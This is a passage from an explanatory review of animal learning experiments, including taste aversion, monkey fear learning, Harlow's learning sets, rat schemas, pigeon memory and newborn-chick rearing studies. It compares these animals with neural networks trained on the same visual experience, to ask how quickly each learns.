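Past experience also affects what an animal learns from one illness. Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, let mice drink sweetened grape Kool-Aid and injected them with lithium half an hour later. Some mice had never tasted the drink, and others had drunk it on each of the four previous days. Two days after the injection, the mice that had been new to the drink strongly avoided it, but the others still preferred it to water. Both groups presumably inherited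 the same readiness to link taste with illness, but four days of safe drinking were enough to prevent one-trial learning.

### Monkeys that learn fear by watching

Rhesus monkeys raised in a laboratory are often unafraid of snakes, but most of them quickly acquire an intense fear after watching a wild-reared monkey panic at one. Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, asked whether monkeys would learn to fear anything that frightened another monkey. To show identical fear of different objects, they filmed two monkeys reacting to a live snake and a large toy snake, then edited the tapes so that the monkeys seemed terrified of a small toy snake in one version and of artificial flowers in the other.

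Cook and Mineka showed one version or the other to 22 laboratory-reared monkeys over 12 sessions, with 12 one-minute displays of fear in each and 144 in all. Before and after the sessions, they put a treat behind a toy snake or flowers and timed how long each monkey took to reach over the object for it. They also counted signs of distress, such as grimacing or retreating to the back of the cage.

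Before watching the tapes, the monkeys reached over the snakes and the flowers as readily as over wooden blocks. Afterwards, those that had watched the snake tapes hesitated much longer at the toy snakes and showed more distress. Those that had watched the flower tapes still reached over the flowers without hesitation.

In a second experiment, 20 other monkeys each watched tapes of a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit, one shown with a frightened monkey and the other with a calm one. Monkeys that saw fear of the crocodile learned to fear it, but those that saw fear of the rabbit came to fear neither toy. Watching a frightened monkey therefore does not by itself make crocodiles alarming. In a companion experiment, monkeys learned about as quickly when flowers signalled a reward as when toy snakes did, so they could tell the flowers apart and learn about them.

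The monkeys were not born afraid of snakes, since they reached calmly over the toys at the start, but they seem to have inherited a readiness to learn this fear from others. The taped experiments do not show learning from one event, because the first test in the crocodile experiment came after four sessions, when the fear had already stopped growing. In another study, Mineka and Cook found significant fear of snakes after one session of watching, but a session can include several displays of fear.

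Cook and Mineka acknowledged that there was little direct evidence that snakes had preyed on these monkeys' ancestors, and even less that crocodiles had. They suggested testing primates that evolved where there were no dangerous snakes. They also could not tell what the monkeys had inherited, which might be something like a stored picture of a snake or a sensitivity to certain features. The toys had no smell or slime and did not move, which rules out several of the features other researchers had proposed.

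### Preparedness and the evidence from people

In 1970 the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed that evolution has prepared each species to learn some associations easily, left it unprepared for others, and made it resistant to still others, which he called contraprepared. Seligman (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, gave an example from his own life. About six hours after eating steak with sauce béarnaise, one of his favourite foods, he began vomiting. The sauce tasted foul to him for at least the next 13 years, but he had no such reaction to the steak or the plates. He later found out that a stomach flu was going round, but this did not change the taste.

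Seligman's story differs from the mouse experiment because the sauce was already familiar to him. He also blamed the wrong cause, which shows a drawback of learning from one event. A learner that starts out strongly suspecting food will sometimes be wrong, and a single trial gives it no chance to notice the mistake.

Seligman then applied the idea to phobias. People often fear snakes, spiders and heights, but rarely hammers or electrical outlets, which can also hurt them. His theory predicted that people would learn prepared fears quickly, lose them slowly and keep them even when told there was no danger. In *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, Ohman and Mineka (2001) extended the theory by proposing that people have an evolved fear module, a dedicated brain circuit centred on the amygdala, which such threats activate automatically.

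Most tests in people pair pictures with mild shocks and measure sweating. The most consistent finding is that the response to snakes and spiders fades more slowly after the shocks stop than the response to flowers or mushrooms, although some researchers have failed to replicate it. *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning* describes the support for preparedness as "varying". Stussi, Brosch and Sander (2015) cite experiments that contradict the idea that ancient threats have a special status. In one, Hugdahl and Johnsen (1989) found that the learned response to pictures of guns pointing at the viewer also resisted fading, although evolution cannot have prepared anyone to fear guns.

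Åhs and colleagues reviewed 23 of these studies in 2018. Del Giudice writes in *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness* that they counted an experiment as support only if its key test was statistically significant. Counting this way makes a review hard to interpret, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference.

Cook and Mineka pointed out a more basic problem with human studies. Every adult has heard about snakes, so researchers cannot separate an inherited readiness from what people have learned from stories and other people's reactions. Experimenters also cannot ethically induce a strong, lasting fear, and a sweating response may reflect attention more than fear. The rat pups and laboratory-reared monkeys are better evidence for innate readiness because the experimenters knew much more about what those animals had experienced.

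### How far a low prior can slow learning

These experiments make Meister's idea plausible, since animals seem to learn some links more easily than others. The review *Classical Conditioning* notes that the factors that influence ordinary associative learning also influence taste aversion. For instance, animals learn to avoid a flavour only if it occurs with illness more often than chance would produce. This is consistent with a common learning process that has different starting points, but does not prove that there is one.

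As the food example showed, though, a low prior adds few trials unless each trial shifts the odds very little. Meister's handicap of 1,000 adds about 10 trials if each trial doubles the odds, and about 1,000 if each raises them by 0.7 per cent. Each trial multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the trial's outcome is if the rule is true than if it is false.

Suppose a mouse turns the steering wheel at random and is deciding whether turning towards the pattern brings water or water comes half the time regardless. If the rule is true, it predicts every outcome correctly, but if water comes at random, it is right only half the time. Each outcome that fits the rule would therefore double an ideal learner's odds in favour of it. Even if the mouse initially considered the rule a million times less plausible, it would need only 20 extra trials. For a low prior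 alone to add 10,000 trials, the rule would have to start out less plausible by a factor with more than 3,000 digits.

The need to rule out false rules also does not explain why a mouse would take thousands of trials to learn. Suppose the mouse starts with a million false rules, such as Meister's example of an itch on the side where the water came, and each has a 50% chance of fitting any given trial. After 20 trials, only about one would have fitted every time. Accidental patterns can delay a mouse for thousands of trials only if it fails to keep track of the evidence.

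A poor representation would have a similar effect. Suppose that by the time the water arrives, the mouse's brain has a correct record of which side the pattern was on only 56 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. An outcome that seems to fit the rule would multiply the odds by 1.12, and one that seems to contradict it would multiply them by 0.88. The odds would grow by about 0.7 per cent a trial on average, so a prior 1,000 times lower would add about 1,000 trials. If the record were correct 52 per cent of the time, the same lower prior would add nearly 9,000.

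The slow laboratory tasks therefore indicate a weakness in how the mouse learns them, in addition to any low expectation it starts with. Single-trial experiments cannot distinguish these two causes. The rats that learned nothing about the light in Miller and Domjan's experiment may have started with very low odds that the light was linked to illness, or one illness may have shifted those odds very little. Researchers would have to measure how avoidance of the light grows over many illnesses to tell which.

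### One-trial learning without a specific inherited link

Evolution has prepared rats to link taste with illness, so a rat that falls ill once after tasting a new flavour only has to learn which flavour to avoid. This explains taste aversion well, and perhaps fear of snakes in monkeys, but not every case of learning from one event.

Gallistel describes experiments in which he and Shahan kept rats in a chamber for long periods before a lever first appeared. The first press brought food after a delay of 2 minutes in one experiment and 16 minutes in another. Each rat had a partner that received food at the same times regardless of what it did, which controlled for any general excitement the food might cause. In most pairs, the rat whose press had produced the food pressed more than its partner after that first reward.

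Rats did not evolve with levers, so they are unlikely to have inherited a specific link between levers and food. They may well have inherited a broader tendency to handle new objects and to connect their own actions with food, as the mice in the labyrinth may have inherited skills for finding their way. Such a broad tendency is harder to test than a link between taste and illness, because experimenters have no obvious opposite pairing to compare it with. The experiment also depended on the long quiet period before the lever appeared, which made a single press and reward stand out.

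## Experiments on how earlier experience speeds later learning

Rats are born with a prior that makes them quick to associate food with sickness. Animals also acquire priors during their lives, and experimenters can measure how much these speed up learning. Some follow the same animals through a long series of similar problems and see whether each new one takes fewer trials. Others train animals in two different ways and then give them the same test. The second method gives stronger evidence, because animals in a long series also get older and more used to the apparatus.

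### Monkeys that learned how to learn

In 1949 the American psychologist Harry Harlow gave rhesus monkeys a series of 344 problems. In each problem, a monkey faced two new objects, one of which covered some food. The monkey pushed one object aside and took the food if it had chosen correctly. The same object hid the food on every trial of that problem, whether it stood on the left or the right. The monkey could only guess on the first trial, but the result showed which object hid the food, so a monkey that understood the task would choose correctly from the second trial on.

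The monkeys were right on 52 per cent of second trials in the first eight problems and on more than 90 per cent in the last 112, as Medin (1972) recounts in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*. At first they improved gradually over the trials of each problem, but by the end they did nearly all their learning between the first trial and the second. Harlow called this change the formation of a learning set, and psychologists also call it learning to learn. Machine learning researchers use the term meta-learning for training a program in a similar way, on a long series of small tasks.

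By Meister's measure, a problem with two objects has a complexity of 1 bit. A monkey that is right 52 per cent of the time has learned about 0.001 bits from the first trial, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time has learned about 0.53 bits, several hundred times as much. The ratio is rough because the 52 per cent comes from only eight problems. If the true figure were 55 per cent, the ratio would be about 70.

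The monkeys learned a new pair in one trial only after long training. Medin describes six trials per problem as conventional, and at that rate 344 problems take more than 2,000 trials. Before this training, monkeys in these experiments typically get extensive practice moving single objects to find food.

No learner could solve these problems in one trial without some such preparation. Suppose a monkey chooses a blue cup on the left and finds food. The food might go with the blue cup or with the left side, or it might change places every time. The first trial fits all three rules equally well. A monkey can reliably choose correctly on the second trial only if it already favours the rule that food stays with the object, and Harlow's monkeys learned to favour that rule on the earlier problems. Harlow also found that their early errors were systematic, which fits this account. For example, monkeys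 kept returning to an object they liked, or left a correct object to try the other one.

Researchers disagree about what carried over from one problem to the next. Some proposed that the monkeys learned a strategy, such as choosing an object again if it was rewarded and switching if it was not. Medin thought a simpler process could explain the results: monkeys generalize the reward they expect from one object to similar objects in later problems. He concluded that learning sets need not involve complex abstraction.

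### Variety, and experience that gets in the way

A large number of trials was not enough to produce a learning set. In one experiment that Medin describes, monkeys did 2,000 trials on the same six problems and then learned new problems no better than monkeys with no training. In another, monkeys saw only four objects, but the experimenter paired the objects in every possible way over 216 problems, so the correct one kept changing. These monkeys immediately did very well on new problems. In a third, monkeys that practised on ten new problems a day did better afterwards than monkeys whose daily ten included seven repeats.

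Experience can also slow learning. On the first trial, Harlow and Schrier placed a single object over the middle food well and let the monkey find food under it. They then offered the same object beside a second one. The monkeys appeared to learn almost nothing from the reward. The experimenters had previously used the middle well only to teach the monkeys to move objects, and Medin suggests that the monkeys had learned to ignore whatever stood there.

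A monkey in these experiments usually gets its second trial 10 to 20 seconds after the first. A high score therefore shows that it can use what it has just seen, but is weak evidence of how long it will remember. Harlow doubted that his monkeys would do much better than chance on old problems, though later experiments found that monkeys remember more than he expected. They remembered answers almost perfectly a day later, and young monkeys did better than chance on 90 old problems after a month. In both cases the monkeys had six trials on each problem, so these results don't show how long they remember after a single trial.

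### A hidden platform that moves every day

Rats can also learn a general rule slowly and then fill in a detail in one trial. In the water maze, a rat swims in a pool of cloudy water until it finds a platform hidden below the surface. Landmarks around the pool help it find its way. In one version of the task, the experimenters keep the platform in one place for the day's four trials and move it overnight. Each day, the rats get much faster between the first trial and the second, according to the British Neuroscience Association's *Shooting your shot* (2022).

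By this stage the rats have had days of practice. They know that the pool contains a platform, that they have to search for it and that it will be in the same place on the next trial. On the first trial of a new day, they only have to learn where it is. In this respect the water maze resembles Harlow's problems, although the rats probably also inherit some skill at finding their way, as the mice in the labyrinth may have.

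Computer models of the task suggest why the preparation helps so much. An early reinforcement-learning model needed many trials to find the platform after it moved. A program that stores the best direction to swim from every point in the pool has to relearn them all when the platform moves. Researchers at the University of Nottingham modelled the rat's estimate of the platform's location separately from its control of the route there. Such a learner can keep its knowledge of the pool and replace only the location. The model shows how slow learning about a place could make later learning fast, though it does not prove that rats learn this way.

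### Rats that learned a new flavour and place in one trial

Tse, Langston and colleagues (2007), in *Schemas and memory consolidation*, tested whether related knowledge helps rats remember new facts. They trained rats in a square arena, 1.6 metres across, with small wells of sand in the floor. Each of six wells was matched with one flavour of food, such as banana or bacon. At the start of a trial, a rat ate a pellet of one flavour in a box at the side of the arena, then had to find the well that held more of that flavour. The experimenters mixed ground-up pellets of all the flavours into the sand so that the rats could not find the right well by smell.

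Each session had six trials, one for each flavour, about an hour apart, with two days between sessions. The rats improved slowly and did reliably better than chance from the tenth session. After about a month, the experimenters replaced two of the six pairs with new flavours in new places and gave the rats one trial on each. A day later they tested the rats with no food in the wells. The rats dug mostly at the correct new place rather than at the other new place or the old ones.

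Each trial took the rats to the correct well more than once, because the well held three pellets and the rats carried the first back to the start box to eat before returning for the others. Even so, about 20 sessions of training had changed the effect of a single trial. In an earlier study, rats that got new pairs every day could also use them after one trial, but steadily forgot them over the next 90 minutes.

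Tse and colleagues explain the result by a schema, an organised framework of knowledge into which new facts fit. To test whether the rats had just become used to the arena and the procedure, the researchers trained nine more rats in two rooms over the same period. The six flavours kept their places in one room, but in the other the researchers reshuffled them every two sessions. The rats then had one trial on each of two new flavour-place pairs in each room. A day later, they remembered the new pairs only in the room where the flavours had kept their places. They ran to the wells equally fast in both rooms, so they seemed equally motivated.

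This is the best evidence in these experiments that earlier experience causes fast learning, because the same rats faced the same kind of test with the same number of trials. It does not show what the rats had learned. They may have built a map of flavours and places that made new pairs easier to store, or they may have learned that places in the reshuffled room were not worth remembering. Either would be a prior learned from experience, but only the map would be a schema in the researchers' sense.

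The benefit did not extend to an unfamiliar arrangement. When experienced rats were moved to a different room, with new flavours and a new layout of wells, they learned six new pairs about as slowly as they had learned their first six. Harlow's monkeys could apply what they had learned to any new pair of objects. Species may account for the difference, but the monkeys had also practised on hundreds of problems and the rats on only a few layouts. Given the results on variety in monkeys, rats trained in many rooms might also have learned to learn.

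### What damage to the hippocampus added

Mammals need the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, to form many new memories, especially of places and events. Tse and colleagues damaged it in some rats at different times and tested what the rats could still learn or remember.

| When the damage occurred | Original six pairs | New pairs, one trial each before the damage | Further new pairs afterwards |
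|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | Did not learn them | – | – |
| 3 hours after the new pairs | Remembered | Forgot | – |
| 48 hours after the new pairs | Remembered | Remembered | Did not learn them |

Within two days, the memory of a single trial no longer depended on the hippocampus. Earlier studies had suggested that this takes about a month in rats. The rats' existing knowledge had therefore helped them both to acquire the new memory and to make it permanent.

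The last column shows that the schema was not enough. Without a working hippocampus, these rats still remembered the original layout but could not add to it after one trial. Fast learning in this task needs both the earlier experience and a brain mechanism that can record one event. A follow-up, *Schema dependent gene activation and memory encoding in neocortex* (2011), found that drugs acting on part of the prefrontal cortex also blocked new learning, so the hippocampus is not the only region needed.

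### Pigeons and baboons that remember pictures

Most demonstrations of one-trial learning use a shock or an illness and a single association. In a more demanding experiment, Cook and Fagot reported that pigeons and baboons learned hundreds of links between pictures and responses after seeing each picture once (*First trial rewards promote 1-trial learning and prolonged memory*, 2009). Nothing about a picture indicated the correct response, so the animals had to memorise each link separately.

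*Capacity and limits of associative memory in pigeons* (Cook, Levison and colleagues, 2005) reports on two pigeons at Tufts University that saw photographs on a screen and chose between a food hopper on the left and one on the right. They did about 120 trials a day for 700 sessions, or roughly 84,000 trials over three years. They had also memorised 40 images for a different experiment a few months earlier. Each set of new pictures joined a growing pool of old ones once a pigeon chose correctly 85 per cent of the time for two sessions in a row.

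This practice did not make the pigeons much faster at mastering a new set. One averaged 7.2 sessions per set over the first 15 sets and 7.4 over the last 15. The other improved from 9.4 sessions to 7.4, which fell just short of statistical significance. Since a session normally included two showings of each new picture, mastering a set took about 15 showings per picture. The pigeons must have learned some pictures at once and others much more slowly. The comparison may hide some improvement, because the later sets were 50% larger and the pigeons had many more old pictures to confuse with the new ones.

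The difference from Harlow's monkeys makes sense if experience helps mainly when problems share something a learner can discover. The pigeons probably knew the procedure from the start, and nothing about one picture helped with the next. They also had to remember 30 new pictures at once, whereas a monkey worked on one pair at a time.

These pigeons are also a useful case for continual learning, since they kept adding new memories over three years. By the end, one was right on 73 per cent of trials with a pool of 1,825 old pictures. Guessing accounts for some of those correct answers. If a pigeon always answers correctly when it remembers and is right half the time when it guesses, then

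pictures remembered = pictures in the pool × (2 × accuracy − 1)

which gives 1,825 × 0.46, or about 840. Cook, Levison and colleagues estimated about 830 for each pigeon, and the number levelled off over the last six months even as new pictures arrived. So the pigeons held on to a large number of memories for months but appeared to be approaching a limit, at least on this task.

In the 2009 study, the animals learned faster when their first response to a picture happened to earn a reward, and the benefit was still detectable six to eight months later. By contrast, monkeys that have formed a learning set do better on later trials of a problem if their first choice was wrong.

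Existing preferences might explain part of the benefit. If a pigeon already tends to go left when it sees a picture of water, and left is correct, it gets food on the first trial and will probably go left again, whether or not it learned anything from the food. Medin describes a similar effect in monkeys, which remembered problems better when their first choice had been correct. The difference disappeared when the experimenter showed one object at a time, so that the monkeys could not choose their favourite. The pigeons also saw the same picture again after a mistake until they got it right, so a "single exposure" that began with an error included at least one more try.

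### Life before the laboratory

Someone who believes that animals learn in a better way could accept all these results and still argue that the animals had very little experience by the standards of machine learning. Harlow's monkeys needed perhaps 2,000 trials and the Edinburgh rats about 120 before they could learn a new pair at once. The DQN network had far more practice at Frostbite and still played badly. Patel makes a similar point about the number of words that people and language models learn from.

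The reply is reasonable, but it replaces a claim about learning from one event with a comparison of how much data each learner has received over its whole history. Laboratory trials cannot settle that comparison because they are a small part of an animal's experience. At one trial every 15 seconds, 2,000 trials take a little over eight hours. A monkey awake 12 hours a day has more than 4,000 waking hours in a year, during which it sees, handles and climbs on objects. None of these experiments measured how much that ordinary experience contributed to later learning.

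Experience outside the tests can affect performance in these tasks. In a 1963 experiment that Medin describes, Cross, Fletcher and Harlow put objects in monkeys' home cages and later used them in two-object problems. The home-cage object was always correct for some monkeys and always wrong for others. Both groups chose better than chance on the first trial of a new problem, where a monkey without that history could only guess.

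*Performance of infant rhesus monkeys on discrimination learning* (Harlow, Harlow and colleagues, 1960) compared monkeys aged 60 to 360 days. From about 150 days, they learned their first two-object problem as well as older ones did. But all the age groups were worse than adults at forming learning sets, and the youngest hardly formed them at all, so the same training helped young monkeys much less. The adults had both more mature brains and more experience, and comparing ages can't show which made the difference. Experimenters would have to control what young animals experience from birth to find out.

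## Experiments that give newborns and neural networks the same experience

In controlled rearing, experimenters raise an animal from birth or hatching and know everything it has seen, a level of control that Harlow lacked. Engineers can then train a neural network on the same sights.

Most comparisons of animals and machines give them different data. If a chick recognises an object after living with that object alone, while a network needs a million photographs of a thousand kinds of thing, the difference may lie in how they learn or in what they learned from. Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, say that a fair comparison requires the animal and the machine to grow up in the same environment and take the same test. If the animal still does better, its advantage must come from what it inherited or from how it learns.

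Justin Wood's group, now at Indiana University, has run most of these experiments, using chickens. Newborn monkeys, rodents and pigeons need a parent, and seeing that parent could shape their vision, according to *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*. Chicks, however, can walk and look after themselves from their first day.

### Chicks that grew up with one object

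Most of the comparisons use an experiment that Wood published in 2013. Chicks hatched in darkness, and researchers wearing night-vision goggles moved each one to its own white plastic chamber, 66 centimetres long. Two of the walls were monitors. The chamber contained no solid objects, and the food was grain because a heap of grain does not keep a fixed shape.

During the first week, the monitors took turns showing one virtual object, about eight centimetres long, that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. Chicks imprint, meaning they become attached to what they see in their first days and try to stay close to it, so Wood could test recognition without training or rewarding them.

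In the second week, each chick took a 20-minute test every hour. One monitor showed the object it had been raised with and the other showed an unfamiliar one, while a camera recorded where the chick spent its time. The familiar object appeared from 12 ranges of viewing angle, 11 of them new to the chick. The unfamiliar object always appeared from the angles at which the chick had seen the familiar one. In most tests, the unfamiliar object was therefore more similar, pixel by pixel, to what the chick had seen before.

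The chicks scored 79 per cent when their object appeared from familiar angles and 69 per cent when it appeared from new ones. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent. Wood concluded at the time that the machinery for recognising objects from any angle was "an inherent feature of the newborn brain".

### Networks trained on views of the same chamber

Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021), in *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine. A virtual agent with a camera on its head moved through it at random, and they kept 10,000 images of the object for each of the four ways Wood had reared his chicks. They used these images to train a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters to every part of an image and combines the results over larger and larger areas.

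The network's training used no labels. In one version, the program made two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours. It then adjusted the weights so that the network encoded the two copies similarly and other images differently. Afterwards the researchers froze the weights and used labelled images to train a simple classifier to distinguish the two objects based on the network's encodings.

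When the classifier learned from 10 of the 12 viewing ranges, all the networks did at least as well as the chicks on the other two. When it learned from one range, the networks trained on altered copies still roughly matched the chicks. Lee and colleagues concluded that such networks are no more "data hungry" than newborn animals.

A convolutional network, however, starts with a useful assumption about how images are organised in space, which is built into its filters. The transformer, the design behind large language models, lacks this assumption and has to learn how the patches of an image relate to one another. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, trained transformers on up to 80,000 images from each virtual chamber, in the order the agent recorded them. The program treated images less than about a third of a second apart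 as views of the same thing and gave them similar encodings.

All but the smallest transformers performed about equally well, and all of them matched or beat the chicks when the classifier learned from 11 viewing ranges. Their scores rose steadily with the number of images. A convolutional network with the same training rule scored 7.3 percentage points higher, so its built-in assumption helped but wasn't necessary.

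### One object, millions of images

Lee and colleagues described chicks raised with a single object as capable of "one-shot" learning. That description is accurate only if one object counts as one trial. In Wood's experiment, the object rocked back and forth about 100,000 times in the first week, and the chick could walk around and look at it from different places throughout.

Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, estimated how many images a chick receives. Some researchers think the brain learns in steps of about a tenth of a second. If each step counts as one image and a newborn sleeps half the time, it receives about 430,000 images on its first day and three million in its first week. One-shot learning in machine learning normally means learning from one image, so the chick is far from a one-shot learner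 by that standard.

Chicks and networks needed amounts of visual experience of the same order, if repeated presentations of each image are counted. The training program went through the 80,000 images 100 times, which makes eight million presentations, and the 2021 networks had 500 passes through 10,000 images, or five million. Counting each image only once makes the networks look far more efficient than the chicks, since by the same estimate 80,000 images amount to only about four hours of a chick's life. The comparison is rough, because nobody has established that a tenth of a second of sight is equivalent to one training image, and successive images are often nearly identical.

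The experiment shows that a learner can get by with very little variety. Pandey and colleagues tested this by training networks on recordings from cameras worn by adults in daily life. These networks did about as well on the chick test as those trained in the virtual chamber. For this task, a large number of views of one object were about as useful as views of many objects.

### What the networks start with

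A network may match a chick because of its design rather than its training. The 2024 study by Pandey and colleagues measured the effect of design by testing untrained networks with random weights, so only the classifier trained on labels learned anything.

| Network | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, trained on successive images | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers, trained on altered copies | 60.1% | 88.9% |
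| 34 layers, trained on altered copies | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The untrained 34-layer network scored higher than the chicks on new views, so its score provides almost no evidence about learning from the chamber. The four-layer network provides much better evidence because it started near chance and gained about 25 points from the images.

The labelled classifier also had an advantage over the chicks, because it learned from labelled images of both objects, whereas a chick got no labels and never saw the second object before the tests. To remove this advantage, Pandey and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct images of a single object, then checked whether they reconstructed it more accurately than the unfamiliar one. The convolutional network and three of the four transformers did. This is a weaker result than a chick's 69 per cent, because it shows a reliable difference in average error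 rather than a correct choice on most trials.

The effect of viewing angle also supports the idea that networks and chicks solve the task in similar ways. The angles that were harder for the chicks were also harder for the networks that learned from successive images. Nearly all of these networks matched the average chick's pattern of performance across angles at least as closely as individual chicks did.

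Much also depends on the training rule. Some programs are trained to treat images close together in time as the same thing, which builds in the assumption that objects last and change gradually. Others are trained to treat a cropped or recoloured image as equivalent to the original, which builds in their designers' knowledge that cropping and colour do not change what an object is. Chicks seem to depend on the first assumption too. If their object moves too fast or jerkily, they do not learn to recognise it properly.

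Because of these results, Wood and his colleagues withdrew their 2013 conclusion. They now think that newborn brains have an innate general ability to learn from sequences of images, rather than innate knowledge of objects, and that this ability is enough to learn object recognition from what the chicks saw. The experiments show that a general learner could do this, but not that chicks learn this way. Experience may have less influence on some other abilities. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) reports that 16 chicks raised in the same kind of chamber continued to expect hidden objects to exist despite evidence against it.

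### Training before hatching

Before an animal's eyes receive light, bursts of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina, and these retinal waves help to organise the visual system. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers Self-Organize Like Newborn Visual Systems When Trained in Prenatal Worlds*, simulated the waves, using settings measured in chicks, and trained transformers on up to 160,000 of the resulting images.

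In newborn visual systems, early stages respond to edges, later stages respond to shapes, and cells at later stages respond to larger areas of the scene. The untrained transformers had none of these features, and the trained ones developed all three. The features did not appear when the researchers scrambled the order of the images, so they depended on the smooth movement of the waves.

The researchers argue that if adapting to prenatal activity can produce this organisation, genes need not have a central role in guiding it. But the embryo's own body produces the waves, before the embryo has seen anything. A genome that builds a retina capable of producing useful waves is, in effect, supplying the training data. The result is better read as an account of how innate structure could arise without a detailed genetic plan, which would also fit Zador's view that a genome holds compressed rules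 for building a brain.

The study examined how the networks organised themselves internally and did not compare their behaviour with chicks' behaviour. A useful next experiment for the argument about fast learning would be to train a network on waves, put it in the virtual chamber and count how many fewer images it needs.

### Machines that have to act

In the studies described so far, researchers fed images to a network and then tested it. A chick has to move around, decide where to look and walk to the right monitor. Pak and colleagues gave networks the same task by putting them into virtual bodies in copies of Wood's chamber. They trained the networks by reinforcement learning for a million steps, using a reward that the program itself generated when the network encountered input that was new or hard to predict.

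| Result | Chicks | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Learned to prefer their own object to a blank screen | 100% | 37% |
| Recognised it from new angles | 87% | 5% |

Another 21 per cent of the machines preferred the unfamiliar object, which looked more like what they had seen in training. The chicks also behaved much like one another, whereas machines of identical design behaved in many different ways.

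Chicks and machines had the same surroundings here, but the machines probably had less experience. At ten steps a second, a million steps is about 28 hours, or a third of a chick's waking week. The difference in reward may have mattered more, because an imprinted chick seeks out what is familiar, while these machines were rewarded for novelty. Pak and colleagues thought the machines' vision was adequate, since similar networks had passed the earlier tests, and suspected that the problem lay in the parts that handle memory, decisions and action.

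A follow-up, *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* (Garimella, Pak and colleagues, 2024), changed the reward to depend on how much of a machine's view the object filled, and nearly all of the machines learned to approach the object. The task was also harder, because chicks and machines grew up with one object turning in front of one background picture and were then tested with the object in front of other backgrounds.

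The chicks recognised their object on every kind of background, but none of the machines did. The machines were drawn to the familiar background as well as the object, and when the background gave no clue to the right choice, they chose at random. Garimella and colleagues found that the machines still failed with bigger networks, a memory for recent images, a filter that picks out movement as the retina does, or ten times as much training. Vision models already trained on very large image collections, including Meta's Segment Anything and DINOv2, also failed.

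Some parts of the pretrained models did separate the object from its background. Garimella and colleagues therefore suspect that the machines had the right features but no way to select them.

The experiment by Garimella and colleagues is the best support in this group for the view that animals have something these machines lack, and it suggests that this is a tendency to treat moving things as separate from their background. Object and background always appeared together in the rearing data, so the reward did not indicate which of them mattered. Only the object moved, but that cue helps only a learner that already has this tendency. Chicks seem to have it from the start, or to acquire it within days from a single example. In either case, a prior explains the result at least as well as a faster learning rule. However, the machines learned by a standard reinforcement-learning method from 2017,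 and Garimella and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a limited number of designs.

### When the chicks fail

Animals do not always learn better than neural networks from the same data. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, Wood and Wood (2024) raised 12 chicks with a moving line drawing of an object and compared them with 11 chicks raised with a shaded version. All 11 learned to recognise their object from new angles. The line-drawing group scored no better than chance on average after more than 100 hours of exposure. Four of the 12 beat chance, but by much less than the chicks raised with the shaded version. Chicks raised with a line drawing that rotated fully, showing six times as many views, also failed.

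*Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* (2024) repeated the experiment with networks. Transformers that learned from successive images succeeded with the normal objects and failed with the drawings, as the chicks did. Convolutional networks trained with the same rule learned from both.

An artificial network learned from line drawings that taught most chicks very little, so it is hard to say which learner is more efficient in general. A chick's prior suits solid objects that move smoothly, and it may be of little use for images that its ancestors never needed to understand. The result also shows that matching scores don't prove two learners work alike. Both kinds of network matched the chicks on normal objects, and a difference appeared only in the unusual rearing condition.

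Wood's group collected the chick data and trained the networks in all these studies, so the findings would be more secure if other laboratories replicated them.

### What infants see

Researchers cannot raise a child in a chamber with one object, so they record what children see, using small cameras on headbands, and train networks on the recordings. According to a 2024 study by Pandey and colleagues, networks trained this way learn to recognise objects and pick them out from their surroundings somewhat as people do, and they also predict activity in several visual areas of the brain.

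The network's experience matches the child's less closely than it does the chick's. The recordings cover only part of each child's day, and Garimella and colleagues object that they leave out important experience from the first months or years. A network trained on them also cannot choose where to look, which the child could do.

Recordings can still show whether children learn from as few examples as people suppose. In a diary study, the psychologist Carolyn Mervis recorded every "duck" her one-year-old son encountered. Most of his experience of ducks came from a toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser. Yet infants of 6 to 12 months can connect some common nouns with objects they have never seen before.

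In *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025) studied the same question using camera recordings of 87 mealtimes from 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months. They identified every object from eight common categories, such as cups, spoons and chairs. On average, a single object made up 48 per cent of an infant's views of its category, and the three most frequent objects made up 78 per cent.

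But infants see those few cups many times. The average mealtime lasted 11 minutes, so a cup that stays in view throughout would appear in more than 6,000 images at ten images a second. The views are often nearly the same and sometimes very different, as when the cup is upside down or half hidden, a mixture Ramirez and colleagues call "lumpy".

They then tested whether lumpy data help a learner. They built small training sets of 1,500 animal faces and 3,600 images of objects, with six categories in each. In the lumpy version, a few individuals supplied most of the images, such as many views of the same dog. In the uniform version, every individual supplied about the same number. They trained three networks from random weights on the labeled images, then tested how well the networks classified new individuals.

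The lumpy sets gave better results in every comparison, though the advantage was small. Many researchers would have expected the more varied sets to do better. Ramirez and colleagues note that theorists often assume built-in knowledge when people learn faster than known methods allow, but part of the explanation may lie in the data.

They did not train any network on the infants' own images or test any infants on the artificial sets, so the link between the infants' lumpy views and their ability to generalise is still a hypothesis. The recordings do show that an infant who sees few examples of a category can still receive a lot of data about it.

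### Language models on a child's supply of words

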